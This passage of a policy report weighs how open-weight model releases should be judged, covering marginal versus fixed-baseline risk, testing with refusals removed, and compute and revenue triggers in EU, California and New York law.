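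The final step, full release, is harder to fit into the three zones. Restricted access can make a yellow model's risk tolerable, but the restriction ends when the weights become public. Full release is consistent with the framework only if GLM-5.3 was green by then, even with its refusals removed. Its success at building exploits was close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, so the release at least needs an explanation of why the risk was acceptable.

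The framework appeared about three months after the release, so Z.ai did not break its own published rules. But Tse and colleagues don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone or say what test result would have kept its weights closed. Without such a result, outsiders can't tell whether the staged release could have led Z.ai to withhold the weights or only delayed them. Z.ai also helped write the framework that would be used to judge its future models, which is a good reason to have someone else check the ratings.

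### The case for marginal risk

Suppose a model stripped of its refusals could help a novice with a dangerous task, but five models already available to everyone could help just as much. Keeping the sixth closed would give little protection and would deny researchers, hospitals and small companies its benefits. This is the best argument for judging a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

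OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, alongside an absolute test. Wallace and colleagues write that comparing the worst-case version with o3 and other open models contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The worst-case version performed worse overall than o3 and not substantially better than the best existing open models.

Existing open models are a fair baseline because attackers can already modify them. A closed model like o3 is a useful measure of ability, but the public can't use it without the provider's safeguards. A new open model that only matched a closed one could therefore still give attackers much more capability than they have now. Tse and colleagues include proprietary models in their baseline, so developers who follow them should separate what the strongest model can do from what the public can get from it with safeguards in place.

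Small increases can also add up. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 10% over the one before, expected harm would end at about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold.

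A rule based only on marginal risk would also let the least cautious developer set the standard. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, the baseline rises, and similar models from other companies appear to add almost no risk.

Both problems arise because the baseline moves with every release. OpenAI avoids them in its High level for biology by comparing a model with the tools of 2021, and Meta defines several of its cyber scenarios relative to what is feasible without frontier AI. If the limit were fixed at 1.5 times the original harm, the fifth release in the example would be the first to fail, at 1.6 times.

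A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can block a model even when equivalent help is already widely available. A sensible compromise would be to set the threshold against a fixed baseline and test models with their refusals removed. A developer that wanted an exception would have to show that attackers could already get the same capability from something they can freely modify, and a government body would track the combined effect of all exceptions.

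Marginal risk could also determine how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard evaluations for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them. This saves effort, but the baseline rises as closed models improve. Once the best closed models can break into well-defended networks, an open model well below them may still be dangerous enough to need full testing.

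### What the law requires

The laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that limit as posing systemic risk. Qwen-2.5-72B is below the limit, since its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation.

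Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The code's second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quoted with approval, called for comparing a model's assessed risk with and without safeguards. The final code, from July 2025, calls for companies to draw out a model's capabilities as fully as realistic misusers could, and it mentions fine-tuning as one method. It also provides for giving evaluators access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Of the three sets of rules, the final code comes closest to calling for a test of latent capability.

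California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Neither Llama-3.1-405B nor GLM-5 reaches that level by the pretraining estimate. Developers of covered models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide on safeguards. The law leaves them to define their own capability thresholds and does not specifically require a test with refusals removed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks from modified versions of their models as well, but the governor vetoed it.

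New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute trigger and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford the paperwork, but it isn't directly related to what a model can do. A smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model without having to publish a framework.

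OpenAI, for example, keeps the two kinds of threshold in separate frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, introduced in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, depends on the legal compute limits (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on those limits and remains the basis for OpenAI's own decisions about dangerous capabilities.

None of these triggers easily covers someone who removes a model's refusal after its release. Tse and colleagues describe an EU rule that makes a person who modifies a model its legal provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusal might qualify because it increases the risk, even though it teaches the model nothing. The rule would be hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader, so the decision regulators can most reliably influence is the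 original developer's choice to publish the weights.
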